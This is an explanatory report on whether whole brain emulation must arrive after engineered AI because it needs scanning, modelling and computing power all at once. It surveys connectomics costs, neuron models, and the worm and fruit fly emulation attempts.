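# Must Brain Emulation Arrive After AI Because It Needs Everything at Once? The Conjunctive Requirements Argument

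## What brain emulation requires and how the argument runs

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model reproduces a brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain does, and for the same reasons. Nobody has yet achieved it for a human or any other animal. Researchers would need to scan a brain finely enough to see its wiring, know how its cells and their connections work, and have a computer large enough to run the model. The conjunctive requirements argument ("conjunctive" means joined by "and") is that AI built by ordinary engineering will probably come first, because it can improve in one respect without improving in others, whereas emulation cannot exist until all three requirements are met.

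Whether brain emulation or engineered AI arrives first matters to people who plan for advanced AI, because a copied human mind and an engineered system raise different safety problems. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to believe that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) will not be an emulation. However, as of 2024, the economist Robin Hanson expected emulated humans before any other cheap form of AGI.

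### Emulation, simulation and engineered AI

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator mimics another machine by reproducing its low-level functions. They use "simulation" for something that matches a system's outputs, and "emulation" for something that also matches the chain of internal causes producing those outputs, at some suitable level of description.

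Sandberg and Bostrom give a stricter version in symbols. A system has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it gives outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains fit this definition badly because they are very plausibly chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy's behaviour stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

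*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a large language model (a program that learns statistical patterns in text) trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, while an emulation would find the stored memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

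Engineered AI, such as today's language models, is AI that people design and train without copying a particular brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares these models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and muscle.

Brain-like AI, or neuromorphic AI, borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular brain. For example, designers might take a learning mechanism that neuroscientists have found in the cortex and build it into their own network. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom describes such a system as having elements "cribbed from biology" without full biological realism. The line between brain-like AI and other AI is blurred, since artificial neural networks began as an idea about neurons. On the question of whether AI or brain emulation arrives first, brain-like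 AI counts as engineered AI because it doesn't copy a particular brain, even if it first appears as a by-product of emulation research.

### Neurons, wiring and level of detail

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron acts on another. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on AI strategy. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

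An emulation requires more than a connectome. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since the mid-1980s, but a faithful emulation of the worm still does not exist. One would also need to know which synapses excite and which inhibit, how strong each is, and how the cells respond over time. A model would also need the plasticity rules by which synapses and neurons change with activity and time, because it could not form new memories without them.

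The level of detail, meaning the finest biological scale that the scan and model must capture, is a separate question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels. Level 1 consists of high-level modules like those in classic AI. Level 4 has individual neurons that fire in spikes, level 5 adds the electrical state of their membranes, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. The list continues down through proteins to single molecules and, at level 11, quantum interactions. Participants in an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap reached a consensus around levels 4 to 6. Two thought that cruder models might be enough, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at the start.

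All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop mattering to the behaviour above. A physicist can predict a laser's light without following each atom, but predicting the large eddies in a turbulent fluid requires computing the small ones. If brains had no such level, emulation would be infeasible. Which biological details an emulation needs is still one of the field's central open questions, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The answer affects every requirement. Emulating a brain at a finer level means more to scan and compute, but it may require less theory, because basic mechanics is better understood than the functions of whole brain areas.

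### Several ways to divide the requirements

Authors agree that emulation needs several things together, but they count them differently. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom names scanning, translation and simulation. Translation is the software step that turns raw images into a model of the tissue, and simulation runs that model on hardware. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to the book, gives the same explanation.

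In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) gives four conditions for brain emulation: enough computing power, a project with the budget to buy it, a scanning technology, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a runnable model. He combines computing power and budget into a single date, the year when the project can afford a big enough machine.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, brain emulation requires recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and "emulation and embodiment", which covers the model, the hardware and a virtual body. *Superintelligence* treats a minimal body and environment as comparatively easy, whereas *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) gives them their own heading. The 2026 memo lists only scanning and "functionalization" (knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change), each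 of which is useless without the other.

From here on, this report counts three requirements: scanning, modelling and computing power. Scanning covers every step from preserved tissue to finished connectome, including the software that traces neurons through the images. Modelling covers the equations for neurons and synapses, their parameter values, and the plasticity rules needed to turn the connectome into a simulation that produces behaviour.

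| Source | Scanning | Modelling | Computing power | Also listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Scanning; tracing, from "translation" | The rest of "translation" | Simulation | Body and environment, within "simulation" |
| Sandberg | Scanning | Neuroscience | Computing power; budget | None |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Mapping structure | Recording activity; building models | Hardware, within "emulation" | Embodiment |
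| *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* | Scanning | Translating the scan into a model | Running the model | Environment and body |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | Scanning | Functionalization | No separate item | None |

Activity recording counts as part of modelling because researchers use the recordings to set parameters that the wiring alone doesn't determine, such as how readily a neuron fires, and then to test whether the finished model behaves like the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell in the foreseeable future. They propose instead to learn how structure determines function in small animals and apply the results to larger brains. If this works, it would remove the need for a complete recording of the human brain being emulated, but the modelling requirement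 cannot be met if the approach fails.

Listing three requirements is only one way to divide the project. Sandberg and Bostrom divide it into twenty capabilities, from tissue fixation to internal bandwidth. Dividing it more finely makes the conjunctive argument look stronger without making the project any harder. The argument's strength depends on how far each requirement can fail or run late independently of the others.

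### The argument in steps

1. A whole brain emulation needs scanning, modelling and computing power, and does not exist until it has all three.
2. Each of them is unfinished, and the date at which each will be ready is uncertain.
3. Engineered AI can progress on one front, such as better algorithms or more computing power, while other fronts stand still.
4. So engineered AI will probably arrive before emulation.

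The claim that emulation needs all of its requirements is factual and close to true by definition, but the requirements can partly substitute for one another. Bostrom notes that researchers with poor scanners and weak computers would need more theory to build a simplified model, and that better technology would reduce the amount of theory needed. How much emulation needs of each requirement therefore depends on the others, although in practice it needs some of each.

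Step 2 mixes two kinds of claim. The claim that the requirements are unfinished is factual, and anyone can check it against the current state of laboratory work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says that neither the scanning pipeline nor the functional models for a human brain are close to ready. The claim about when the requirements will be finished is a matter of probability. Step 3's claim about AI is also factual, but it is harder to check because nobody has a list of what the finished AI system will need.

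The steps above imply that emulation arrives no earlier than its slowest requirement, but they do not establish when AI arrives. A project with one very hard task can take longer than a project with three moderate ones, so the argument also needs an assumption about how hard engineered AI is. Even with that assumption, the argument supports only the conclusion that emulation will probably arrive after AI, not that it must.

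"First" here means first to reach transformative capability, not first to be demonstrated. Bostrom's definition of human-level machine intelligence in The Conversation, a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, serves as a rough threshold. A 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University falls well short of it. According to Schons, they simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time, using educated guesses for the connections. A distorted copy that didn't preserve the original's personality would still qualify if it could do most of the original's intellectual work.

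This choice of endpoint affects how forecasts should be read. According to the 2026 memo, expert dates for human emulation generally refer to running a brain for a few seconds. A model without plasticity rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn a job. Comparing these dates with forecasts of general AI therefore favours emulation, because its milestone is easier.

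### Where the argument comes from

The argument developed over several works. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that slow progress in one area could hold back the others, and they mentioned AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. But they thought emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of its distance from success, so they did not present emulation as the obvious loser. In Sandberg's 2014 model, emulation arrives only when the last of its requirements is met.

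In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom wrote that one could rule out emulation in the near future, "within the next fifteen years, say", more confidently than AI, because emulation needed several difficult precursor technologies that did not yet exist. He saw no such barrier to AI. Somebody could in principle write a seed AI, a program able to improve its own design, on an ordinary personal computer of the day, and he thought it conceivable but unlikely that the right insight would come soon.

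His fifteen years end in 2029, and the prediction about emulation looks safe so far, because expert estimates in the 2026 memo put a human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. But the contrast concerns only the earliest date at which each technology could arrive, and people draw a broader conclusion from it. An insight that might come tomorrow might also take a century, so AI's better chance of arriving very early does not by itself give it the earlier expected date.

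Bostrom also grants emulation an advantage here. It requires very sophisticated technology but, as he puts it in The Conversation, "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". A funder can buy more microscopes and larger computers but can't schedule a theoretical insight. If engineered AI still lacked one hard idea that was slow to come, emulation could arrive first even though it has to meet all its requirements.

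## Scanning a whole human brain at synaptic resolution

Money and engineering can do more to meet the scanning requirement than either of the other two. Microscopes already resolve single synapses, and researchers have used them to map the entire brains of worms and flies. The problem is the size of the human brain. The largest piece imaged this finely, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy, has a volume of about one cubic millimetre. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger.

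### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Laboratory staff first fix the brain by running chemicals through it to stabilise its structure as they kill the animal, and then they take the brain out. All current methods of mapping synapses work on dead tissue, so nobody could survive a scan that used them.

For electron microscopy, staff next soak the tissue in osmium or another heavy metal to make the cell boundaries visible. *The mind of a mouse*, a 2020 commentary in the journal *Cell*, lists staining a whole mouse brain evenly and slicing it without losing any tissue as hurdles still to be overcome. A mouse brain is smaller than one cubic centimetre and a human brain is about 1,200, so staff would have to cut the human brain into slabs before staining it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, slabs one millimetre thick give reliable results, but cutting them cleanly gets harder as brains get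 bigger.

The next step is to slice the tissue much more thinly or to expand it. In electron microscopy, a diamond knife or an ion beam removes layers between 5 and 100 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In expansion microscopy, researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and expands the tissue evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish points closer than about 250 nanometres, but once the tissue has expanded sixteenfold in every direction, the microscope can show details that were originally about 20 nanometres across. At that expansion, a human brain would fill about five cubic metres.

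After imaging, software aligns the pictures and traces each neuron through the stack. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges different neurons into one. People correct these errors by hand, which is called proofreading.

Small error rates matter because neurons are long. At 20 nanometres per image, one millimetre of axon (a neuron's outgoing fibre) crosses 50,000 images. The best alignment software that Zanichelli and colleagues cite leaves 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. If those misalignments were spread evenly, that millimetre would contain about 30 of them, and some axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

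Proofreading teams aim for a chosen level of completeness, usually judged by how many connections belong to well-reconstructed neurons. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating proofreading, calls it intractable to ensure that an entire segmentation (the software's division of the images into cells) is correct. A finished connectome therefore still has loose fragments in it, and an emulation built from it would lack the connections on those fragments.

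### Why throughput lags behind resolution

Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons are about 50. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) estimates that following the finest fibres requires voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a few tens of nanometres across. Connectomics researchers usually ask for 10 to 20 nanometres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Electron microscopes achieved a resolution finer than 2 nanometres in 1944, so resolution has not been the obstacle for a long time.

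Speed is the obstacle, because halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of X-ray facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, plans to map a human brain at 300 nanometres. Its next phase aims for 0.2 cubic millimetres per second, which would cover the whole brain in about ten weeks. But 300 nanometres is too coarse to show individual synapses, and a scan of the same brain at 10 nanometres would have 27,000 times as many voxels.

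Manufacturers have made electron microscopes faster by splitting the beam. The best machines scan with 91 beams at once and peak at 3.6 billion voxels per second, but downtime and sample changes reduce their round-the-clock average to between 100 and 200 million.

As a result, complete maps exist only for small animals. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counted eleven individuals with fully mapped brains, nine worms and two fruit flies. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, describes a map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

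The next animal is likely to be a zebrafish larva. A team from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned the same animal's brain. In 2026, Schons wrote that the team was still proofreading and expected to finish the connectome that year. The largest densely reconstructed volume of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected just over 1,700 of its axons.

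### Scaling up to a human brain

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels 10 nanometres across. One microscope averaging 200 million voxels per second would need about 80 years to image it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore project that 20 microscopes could do it in four years, though nobody has tried. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. That figure is a rough estimate from a 2026 forum memo, and it assumes that imaging time grows only in proportion to volume.

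The same memo has rough estimates for expansion microscopy. They start from LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), a 2025 method whose developers imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, several times as long as with electron microscopy. But a light microscope called ExA-SPIM records voxels about 56 times as quickly. If it could work at LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

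Other estimates for electron microscopy are mostly higher. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 planning report from the British health charity Wellcome, assumed that a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, according to Schons. Zanichelli and colleagues give two further figures that don't match their own projection. They scale up from a current Allen Institute project to get 40 to 50 microscopes for five years for a mouse brain, and they cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes for ten years for a human brain. The table converts all of these into microscope-years and scales between mouse and human by volume alone.

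| Basis of the estimate | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy at 200 million voxels per second | 80 | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, Wellcome's plan | 100 | 240,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 30,000 microscopes for ten years | 125 | 300,000 |
| Electron microscopy, scaled from the Allen Institute project | 200–250 | 480,000–600,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 370 | 890,000 |
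| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 |

The figure of 190,000 is best read as an optimistic estimate for electron microscopy at this resolution, because it uses the top of the range for average speed. At 100 million voxels per second, it would double. Even the Allen Institute row's figure of 40 to 50 microscopes for a mouse brain may be too low. That project has two microscopes and five years for 10 cubic millimetres. Scaling that up in proportion would give 100 microscopes for a mouse brain, although the five years also have to cover developing the method.

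The assumed voxel size matters more than any of this. At 20 nanometres, which is still within the range researchers ask for, a scan has one-eighth as many voxels, and the total for a human brain drops to about 24,000 microscope-years. But thin axons are harder to follow in coarser images, so proofreaders would have more to correct.

The 16,000 figure is the most speculative in the table because it combines the speed of one instrument with the resolution of another. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at an effective resolution of 250 by 250 by 750 nanometres, far too coarse for tracing every neuron. A new lens and greater expansion should bring the sideways resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres, still coarser than LICONN's 20. Zanichelli and colleagues regard combining fast optics with LICONN-like tissue preparation as the clear way to scale up, and say this could match the speed of electron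 microscopes.

If it works, it would cost far less than electron microscopy. An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so 30,000 of them would cost from $15 billion to $300 billion before maintenance. An ExA-SPIM system costs at most about $250,000. Finishing 16,000 microscope-years in ten years would take 1,600 systems, or about $400 million. Staff would have to repeat the imaging for each extra round of staining, so a scan that records many proteins could cost several times as much.

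Storing the images is a smaller problem. Scanning a human brain at 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, compared with a worldwide storage capacity of about 16 zettabytes in 2025. But existing methods can compress the images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing, which would bring the total to around 20 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that data rates would not stop a well-funded project from imaging a human brain in about a year.

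### How the cost of tracing fell

In 2023 the biggest expense was human proofreading. Schons reports that Wellcome estimated $200–300 million for imaging one mouse connectome and another $7–21 billion for proofreading it, with up to 17 years of work in total. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, adapted the same report and put proofreading at more than 95% of the cost. Its own breakdown supports that figure only at the top of the proofreading range, because it also includes about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. If proofreading cost $7 billion, its share would be about 86%.

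Neurons in mammals are slow to check. A proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, but about 40 hours for the local branches of one pyramidal neuron (a common large cell type) in mouse cortex. At $10 an hour, the outsourced wage that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, checking that one cell costs about $400.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, is designed to reduce this cost. It first segments the images into fragments and proposes many ways of joining them. A second network, trained on thousands of human-verified neurons, then scores how much each proposed shape looks like a real neuron and rejects the implausible ones. In a test on all the axons in one volume of mouse cortex, its developers reported about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method, and up to 84 times more tissue proofread in the same time.

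Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, as the 84-fold comparison suggests, a mouse brain would need about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. At the old speed it would need about 625 million hours and $6.3 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range, so the claimed saving is consistent with the earlier estimates. But the saving comes from a preprint and a single high-quality dataset, and Zanichelli and colleagues call it a step change only if it holds up on other data.

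Proofreading a human brain at the same speed would take about 18 billion hours, the equivalent of nine million people working full time for a year, and would cost about $180 billion. Getting the cost below $1 billion would require a further improvement of about 180 times. Schons's target for a billion-dollar human connectome is one cent per neuron for the whole process, whereas proofreading alone currently costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

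E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart with a method called PRISM. Viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination of them, which serves as a barcode. Researchers then expand the tissue fivefold and stain for the proteins in several rounds. If a slice is missing or damaged, software can match the barcodes on either side of the gap instead of following the fibre across it. In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with PRISM than with single-colour methods, and PRISM matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of microns.

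Neurons have to make the barcode proteins themselves, so the viruses must reach them while the brain is alive. A human donor would have to accept a brain-wide genetic treatment before death. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an injection into the bloodstream that reaches 5–20% of brain cells, and reaching nearly all of them will need further breakthroughs. Barcodes may therefore make mouse connectomes cheap without doing the same for human ones.

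Schons estimates that combining expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER now makes a full mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million. Nobody has yet used the three together on a whole brain, and PATHFINDER's published test used electron microscope images rather than expanded tissue. Later in the same essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, even if proofreading is almost fully automated. That still implies a more than tenfold drop from Wellcome's lowest figure in three years. He multiplies by a thousand for the human brain and gets about $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for each one after it.

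### Molecules that a scan can miss

Electron microscope images show where a synapse is and how big it is, but very little about which receptor proteins it contains, which neurotransmitter it uses or which ion channels sit in the membrane nearby. Synapses that look alike can behave differently because their molecules differ. Electron microscopy also tends to miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which are only about 2 nanometres wide.

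Expanded tissue can supply some of this, because researchers can add antibodies that attach to chosen proteins and glow. LICONN's developers labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and another that marks gap junctions between astrocytes (a type of non-neuronal brain cell). They also trained a neural network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which would reduce the number of stains needed. Another group imaged more than 20 proteins in one mouse sample. But these volumes are small, and according to Schons, no complete connectome of any animal came with molecular labels as of October 2025.

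If a scan leaves out a molecule that turns out to matter, the omission could be very expensive. Some electron microscopes cut away each layer after imaging it, so no tissue is left to scan again. In array tomography, staff keep the slices on a wafer or tape and can stain and image them again. Expanded tissue also allows several rounds of staining. But restaining helps only if the missing molecule survived the preparation, and imaging a human brain again could mean running thousands of microscopes a second time.

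If the aim is to emulate one particular person, a failed scan can't be repeated, because that brain is gone. A generic human emulation could use another donor's brain, and Schons expects the first models to be generic, with data pooled from many individuals. A failed scan would then waste billions of dollars and delay the project by several years, but not end it. Either way, it makes sense to scan and emulate whole mice first, to find out which molecules the models need (the subject of the next section).

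### What has to happen, and by when

The first step is a complete mouse connectome, which would show that a laboratory can stain, cut and image a whole mammalian brain without losing track of its neurons. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. These dates are ambitious. Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times that charting a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with current methods, and that finishing within ten years would require new ones. Changes in NIH funding in early 2025 also seem to have hit one of the programme's main projects, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, although the technical work appears to be continuing.

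After that, someone would have to build a microscope that images expanded tissue at about 20 nanometres and at ExA-SPIM's speed, and then make well over a thousand of them. The alternative is tens of thousands of electron microscopes. Proofreading would also have to get at least a hundred times cheaper again, and this is where better AI is most likely to help. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the other steps as much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast people can process tissue.

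Schons's optimistic forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, provided that researchers first succeed with an animal of under a million neurons. He adds that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Since the scan has to come before the emulation, his optimistic case implies that human scanning is ready by the mid-2040s, and the longer estimates move that to as late as the last decades of the century. The early date also depends on funding, because if the imaging takes ten years, somebody must start buying thousands of microscopes in the mid-2030s, only a few years after the first mouse connectome could be finished.

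## Modelling neurons and synapses accurately enough

A finished scan would describe dead tissue, so running an emulation also requires a model of how neurons and synapses behave. The best evidence on how hard such a model is to build comes from worms, flies and fish, because their nervous systems are small enough that scanning and computing power are no longer the main obstacles.

### What a neuron model computes

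A neuron has a voltage across its membrane, the thin wall around the cell. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the axon to the synapses at the far end.

The leaky integrate-and-fire model reproduces little more than that. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied it to the whole central brain of a fruit fly. Each neuron follows two equations:

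dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is currently receiving. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses raises g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts, or lowers it by that much if the synapse is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back towards rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Solving the equations with these values shows that about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

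Hodgkin–Huxley models replace the fixed threshold with ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane:

C dv/dt = I − Σ g_k (v − E_k)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the incoming current. Each type of channel, k, adds a current that depends on how many of those channels are open (g_k) and on the voltage at which their current reverses (E_k). The channels open and close as the voltage changes, so the equations produce the spike without the modeller having to set a threshold. A multi-compartment model also divides the neuron's branches into short pieces, each with its own equation, in case the branches do some of the computing.

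More detailed models need more computing power and have more unknown parameters. Schons estimates that a single model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of parameters, and that detailed versions often have millions.

Modellers set the parameters by fitting them to recordings. They give the model the same stimulus that a real neuron received, compare the two responses, adjust the parameters to shrink the difference, and repeat. Then they test the result on recordings they had held back. But different parameters can fit the same recording. A neuron might fire because one neighbour excited it or because another stopped inhibiting it, and a recording alone may not show which. So Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to add perturbation experiments, in which they switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and measure how the others respond.

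### Learning and frozen synapses

The equations above cover only fast signalling. Brains also change on longer timescales, and neuroscientists understand these changes less well the longer they take.

| Process | Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast signalling | Milliseconds to seconds | Voltages and synaptic currents |
| Short-term plasticity | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | A synapse briefly passes on stronger or weaker signals |
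| Long-term plasticity | Minutes to hours | A synapse's lasting strength |
| Structural plasticity | Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear |

In the fly model, connection strengths are fixed. A stimulus changes only v and g, and both soon return to rest. A fifth of a second after a single input, its effect on the neuron's voltage has fallen to about one ten-thousandth of its peak. The model will then respond to the next stimulus just as it did to the first, so it can't learn. Loops of neurons that keep one another active can hold information for longer, as when a person keeps a phone number in mind, but the information is lost once the activity stops.

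Modellers do have rules for how synapses change. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. For spikes Δt apart, modellers usually set the change in strength to A₊e^(−Δt/τ₊) in the first case and −A₋e^(−Δt/τ₋) in the second. Researchers fitted such rules to laboratory experiments in which they made pairs of cells fire in set patterns. Nobody knows whether the same rules hold during normal brain activity.

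Plasticity rules, which describe how synapses change, are hard to work out because scans use dead tissue and so capture only one moment. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but their activity may not resemble a brain's. The rules also seem sensitive to chemistry that most models leave out. For example, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and sleep loss both impair the formation of memories. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might behave like the original at first but drift away from it over days or weeks.

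### The worm as a test case

Biologists published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of work. According to Schons, a single computer chip of the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. No one has yet emulated the worm faithfully, even though the necessary scanning and computing power have been available, at least roughly, for forty years.

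The worm is the clearest practical support for the claim that emulation must meet every requirement, though it is an imperfect case because the 1986 wiring diagram was incomplete. Its makers combined images from five animals, and electron microscopy often misses gap junctions. Some of the worm's signals also bypass the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated single neurons with light and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides (small signalling proteins), and no simulation of the worm includes them.

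A common reply is that worms are unusually hard to record. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that its body bends into shapes no current software can follow. He says the best recordings capture about half the neurons in immobilised worms and under a third in freely moving ones. The second figure may be too low, since the report he co-wrote describes recordings of about 150 head neurons, half the worm's total, in some 60 freely moving worms. Each recording lasted only 16 minutes and captured fewer than two images per second.

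The reply is a good reason not to assume that every animal will take forty years. Most worm neurons also seem to use gradual voltage changes instead of spikes, so the worm may be a poor guide to animals with more typical neurons. And few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But the modelling requirement can go unmet because recording is too difficult, and mammal brains are even harder to record in full.

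Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to predict worm activity from recordings of 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks could predict about 14 seconds ahead (20 steps of around 0.7 seconds each). Zanichelli and colleagues report that, based on how quickly errors fell as data grew, predicting about two minutes ahead (180 steps) would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, about 30 times as many.

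BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead models the biology in detail. It has 136 multi-compartment neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and it controls a simulated body with 96 muscles. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and derived the parameters of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of model neurons was correlated much as it is in real worms. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag, and it stops moving forward if the synapses or gap junctions are removed.

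According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the correlations between BAAIWorm's neurons differed from the recorded ones with a mean squared error of 0.076. That is a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the developers had tuned the synapses to reproduce those recordings. The model also leaves out more than half the worm's neurons, shows one main behaviour and cannot learn.

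### What the fruit fly models reproduce

The fly model does surprisingly well for something so simple. Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons the same electrical properties, took synapse counts from the connectome, and used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. The only number they could adjust was the strength per synapse.

The team tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis (its feeding tube), and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the base. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

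The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. Fourteen types caused movement. The model had predicted 10 of them, with one false alarm. This is better evidence for the model than its overall accuracy of 95%, because always predicting no movement would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen. Some of the correct predictions were new discoveries. For example, the model predicted that one group of taste neurons, previously linked to attraction to salt, would suppress feeding.

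The errors follow from what the model leaves out. Activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because all its neurons are silent until something activates them, so Phantom has nothing to switch off. The model also failed on Usnea, a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. It also omits gap junctions, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger. Its successes are confined to a few circuits, and even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of its neurons.

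In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems announced on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team, which included Shiu, connected his 2024 brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events such as contact with sugar activate sensory neurons in the model. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. The team chose the conversion rules partly by hand, and the simulated visual activity in the video has little effect on what the fly does.

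The virtual fly walks to food, stops to groom and eats, but Eon's account contains no numerical comparison with living flies. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video is weak evidence about the brain model. Controllers in the body model already know how to walk and groom, so a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) would produce much the same video. Roughly 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* supports the essay's point by describing another virtual fly, which walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial neural network trained to imitate recorded movements.

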